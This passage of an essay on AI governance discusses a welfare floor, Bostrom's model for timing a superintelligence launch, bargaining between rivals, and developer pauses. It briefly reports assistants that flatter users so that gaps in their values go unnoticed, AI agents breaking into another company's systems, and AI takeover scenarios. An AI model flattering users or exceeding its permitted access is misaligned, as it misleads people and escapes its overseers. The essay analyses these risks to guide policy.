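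AI assistants could make these signs hard to see. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses a model to describe a "trust trap". Users trust an assistant that closely fits their preferences, so they use it more. It then influences them more, which keeps their preferences close to the ones it learned at the start. If the assistant also flatters them, they may not notice any gap between what it does and what they would now want. This result comes from a model, not from observing a real society, but if millions of people relied on such assistants, public opinion could stay the same for reasons unrelated to whether people were right.

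*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar problem for governments. If officials build the values of 2026 into the systems that allocate resources, by 2050 those systems could be working against people's changed preferences. The paper also predicts that public institutions will lose the staff and skills they need for long-term planning, so fewer people could correct the systems even if they saw the problem. This account is a scenario, but losing skills through disuse is a familiar risk in any automated job.

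As a precaution, a government could pass a harmless amendment every few years, such as raising the threshold from 20 to 20.1 for a month, to practise making changes and check that the AI systems enforcing the threshold comply. It could also ask randomly chosen citizens to discuss major rules without AI assistants, or with assistants from several developers, and compare their conclusions with the values built into the system. If the differences kept growing and no amendment followed, people would have good reason to think that the floor was now holding back improvement. Ideally, they would discover this while they could still change it.

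## How a floor changes the pace of development and dealings with rivals

A floor seems to favour slow and careful development of AI, since if the goal is only for everyone to have enough, planners gain little by hurrying towards something better. But delay also adds to the shortfalls, because many people are below any plausible threshold today and some of them will die before AI can help them.

### The case for hurrying

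In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a successful launch to bring medicine that reverses ageing.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately is better than never launching if the risk of failure *x* satisfies

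(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *P*(*t*) be the risk of failure if the launch happens after *t* years. Average remaining life is then

40(1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 e^(−*t*/40)(1 − *P*(*t*)).

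The first part is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance of success and by the 1,400 years of life that follow. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people die during that year, each losing an 80% chance of a very long life. The two effects nearly cancel, so the best delay is only 8 months.

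The first four rows of the table show Bostrom's results for three starting risks when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds one assumption to the row above it. The last row applies the earlier requirement of at least a 90% chance of an acceptable outcome and counts every successful launch as acceptable.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
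|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Wait until the risk is 10% | 6.6 years | 15.3 years | 19.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of distant centuries of life. A better life after the launch shortens the wait, while diminishing value makes people more cautious again. Even then, they launch with an 18–21% chance that everyone dies. The 90% requirement adds five to eight years to the wait, so on these figures a floor clearly favours caution.

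The gap could be smaller if researchers learn much faster once they can study the finished system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, that system already exists, and safety work removes risk at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to about 10.5%. Getting it to 10% takes less than another year. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several scenarios he even favours speeding up the early stage so that the rapid safety gains come sooner. This advice depends on those gains occurring, and there isn't yet much evidence that they will.

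### The people who can't wait

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off shortens the best timeline further, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Those who are old or seriously ill also can't wait for better odds. He doesn't calculate the size of this effect.

A sufficiency threshold may lead to a different conclusion. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, which sets such a threshold for length of life. On this view, it is unfortunate to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. The best timeline would then be significantly longer, because most of the 1,400 years would lose their value and a failed launch would deprive young people of the years they need to reach 70. Bostrom rejects the view because he suspects that long lives seem less valuable only because old age now brings illness and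 loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people still value life, but it doesn't show that they have as strong a claim to more years as a child does.

The harm from delay can also be measured in lifetime welfare. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose half of them die with a welfare level of 15, and that a successful launch a year earlier would have brought them to the threshold of 20. The delay then adds a shortfall of 155 million units. The AI takeover in the earlier example caused a shortfall of 40 billion, so a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of that takeover by about 0.4 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, with a risk of 20%, the reduction has to be about 2 points. The required reduction is smaller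 with a floor because a floor doesn't count the centuries that people would gain after reaching the threshold.

Some of the harm from waiting is also avoidable. By the earlier estimates for cash transfers, the world could end most extreme poverty now for a small share of its income, without superintelligence. The argument for speed is harder to answer for ageing and incurable disease, but progress on them before the launch would make waiting less harmful. In the scenario above, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as the system exists.

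### Counting people who aren't born yet

Bostrom leaves future generations out of these calculations, but notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best if everyone who might ever live counts. In a simple model of this kind, which Bostrom credits to Binder, it is best to keep waiting as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch by a greater proportion than it lowers the chance of surviving other threats to civilisation. If those threats carry a risk of 0.1% a year, AI risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years, compared with 8 months when only people now alive counted.

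Even a little concern for future people makes a large difference to the optimal launch date. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* changed the paper's model so that people would accept a 10% loss of life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the optimal launch moves from 8 months away to about 11 years away, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%.

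Another reader objected that the paper's moral assumption determines its answer. If only the lives of existing people matter, and only AI can make those lives very long, then of course existing people should accept a large risk of extinction. The reader also thought nearly any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. Both replies seem fair. But even if only people now alive count, those who want humanity to continue lose something they care about if it ends, and the model leaves out that loss.

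A third objection matters more to a planner using a floor. The model includes long life, ordinary life and death, but no fate worse than death. A launch would therefore count as a success in the model even if a few people gained control of superintelligence and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Because the planner would count that outcome as a failure, the risk that matters to them is higher than the risk of extinction alone.

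### Why "enough" is easier to share

Pace also depends on rivals, because a government or company that fears losing to another may launch before it thinks it should. A floor can help if both sides care much more about getting enough than about getting everything.

Suppose two rivals can either split the world's resources equally or fight for them, with each having a 50% chance of taking everything. If value equals the square root of a side's share, a guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, while fighting is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, so both sides prefer to split. Each would accept any guaranteed share above a quarter, since √0.25 = 0.50, which leaves half the resources to bargain over. If value is instead proportional to the share, a guaranteed half and fighting are both worth 0.50, so neither side gains by settling unless fighting would destroy some of the resources.

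Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued that abundance strengthens the case for sharing. Suppose two rivals each have 1 unit now and AI raises the total from 2 to 2,000. An equal split would give each rival 1,000 times what it had, and seizing the other's share would only double that. Bostrom similarly suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people would generally prefer a guaranteed galaxy to a one-in-a-billion chance of owning a billion galaxies.

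Abundance matters even more if a side cares only about reaching a fixed threshold. If each side needs 60% of the resources to have enough, an equal split leaves both short, while a fight gives each a 50% chance of getting enough, so they will fight. If each needs only 1%, they can both have enough and still leave 98% for other purposes.

This also suggests a bargain between people who want a floor and people who want the best future. Modest has only 0.6% of Vast's total welfare. If resources convert into welfare at the same rate in both, total utilitarians could guarantee decent lives for 10 billion people and keep more than 99% of what they wanted. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) recommends such deals because they satisfy many moral views while giving up very little. In its example, people with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and total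 utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach, so each group gets a future close to the best it could imagine.

### When there is little to trade

Two groups may also be able to pursue both their aims with the same resources. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they could create a society whose members are very happy and very wise. But similar views don't always combine well. Forethought describes two people who value worship but want to worship different gods. Each may find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist than with the other believer, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods.

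Bargaining is hardest when each side wants as much as possible of a different thing and never values additional amounts less. For example, a group that wants to fill the universe with one kind of experience gains almost nothing when another group creates a different kind. The insatiable selfish desires described earlier cause the same problem. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year, which is weak evidence that such desires persist even in very rich people.

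A floor can guarantee everyone decent housing, but not higher status than their neighbours. If two rulers each want the grandest monument in the galaxy, at most one can have it, however rich they both are.

The timing of a deal also matters. Suppose someone cares enormously about the first 1% of resources they get, and only slightly about anything beyond that, but always wants more. Before they have the 1%, they may agree to give up the rest in exchange for it. Once they are rich enough to have it anyway, all they still want is more, so they will bargain for as much as they can get. This is another reason to agree on guarantees of a decent life before anyone knows who will lead in AI.

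Forethought also warns that some good bargains may never happen. If a few people hold all the power, they have no need to trade with anyone else. A majority may also ban something that it barely dislikes but a minority values highly. For example, voters with no interest in digital minds might ban their creation, even though another group would have paid a great deal to give such minds good lives. Letting minorities buy exemptions could prevent that loss, but it could also let rich people buy their way out of important protections.

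### Threats against people who care

Bargaining also makes threats possible. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. If bad lives count for more than good ones, or take fewer resources to create, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

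A commitment to a floor creates the same weakness, because a rival could threaten to create a billion digital minds at a welfare level of 5 unless planners handed over resources. Planners who gave shortfalls absolute priority would surrender everything they had above the threshold to prevent it. Under the weaker rule that subtracts the squared shortfalls from total welfare, those minds would lower the score by 220 billion units, so planners would give up no more than that, which is about 0.3% of the welfare in Vast. This is another reason to keep the weight on shortfalls finite. A reputation for refusing such demands would protect planners better, but if the rival didn't believe they would refuse, a billion minds might suffer.

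Laws against such threats would help, though Forethought isn't sure that all sides would accept them or that they would last. People who benefit from threats have a reason to refuse. Planners could still try to include a ban in an early agreement.

### Keeping a promise to slow down

A deal that both sides prefer can still fail if either gains by breaking it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in this position. Suppose two rivals agree to slow down and split the benefits equally. If both race instead, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys everything, and otherwise each is equally likely to take all the benefits. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of taking everything and the other gets nothing. The table shows how much each side values three outcomes, depending on how fast the value of extra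 resources falls.

| Value of a share | Both keep the deal | Break it while the other keeps it | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share itself | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Its square root | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Its tenth root | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

In the first two rows, each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Enforcement is therefore still needed even when goals are fairly easy to satisfy. In the third row, half the resources are almost as good as all of them, so a side that trusts the other has no reason to cheat. It would still race if it expected the other to, because 0.40 is better than nothing. Inspections could help by giving each side more assurance that the other isn't racing.

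In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warn that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, partly so that others can verify the company's promises. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

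He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Companies might move their work to less careful countries, governments might exempt their armed forces, and the system needed to enforce the pause might become totalitarian. If hardware kept improving during the pause, AI could also advance more suddenly when it ended. These risks are stronger objections to a badly designed pause than to a short, verified one, but an agreement strong enough to prevent cheating for decades would be hard to keep from becoming permanent.

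### What developers have done about pace

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, it won't use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Kahn (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

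These delays probably postpone dangerous AI by much less than their length suggests. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait could matter more if the company kept to it for every new model. The group expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate a delay of 37 days before superintelligence. Researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

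Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. None of these measures adds nearly that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down a little. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of one-off decisions. Anthropic can reply that a company acting alone can only use up its lead, which is rarely more than a few months among US companies.

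If a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile, as in Bostrom's model, a training delay of two or three days has to lower it by only about 1 in 7,000. Better security for the model's weights might well do that, though nobody has measured it.

Amodei's stated aim resembles part of a floor. In the November essay, he says that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That works like a limit on acceptable plans, but he doesn't say how small the risk has to be. Lifland wants developers to wait until they know "with high confidence" how to build dangerous AI safely, which is stricter but also has no number. Neither sets a level of welfare that everyone should reach. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create abundance,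 but he describes these as benefits to pursue, not conditions for success. Developers could keep the risk of disaster very small and still bring about a future like Crowded, in which nobody has enough.
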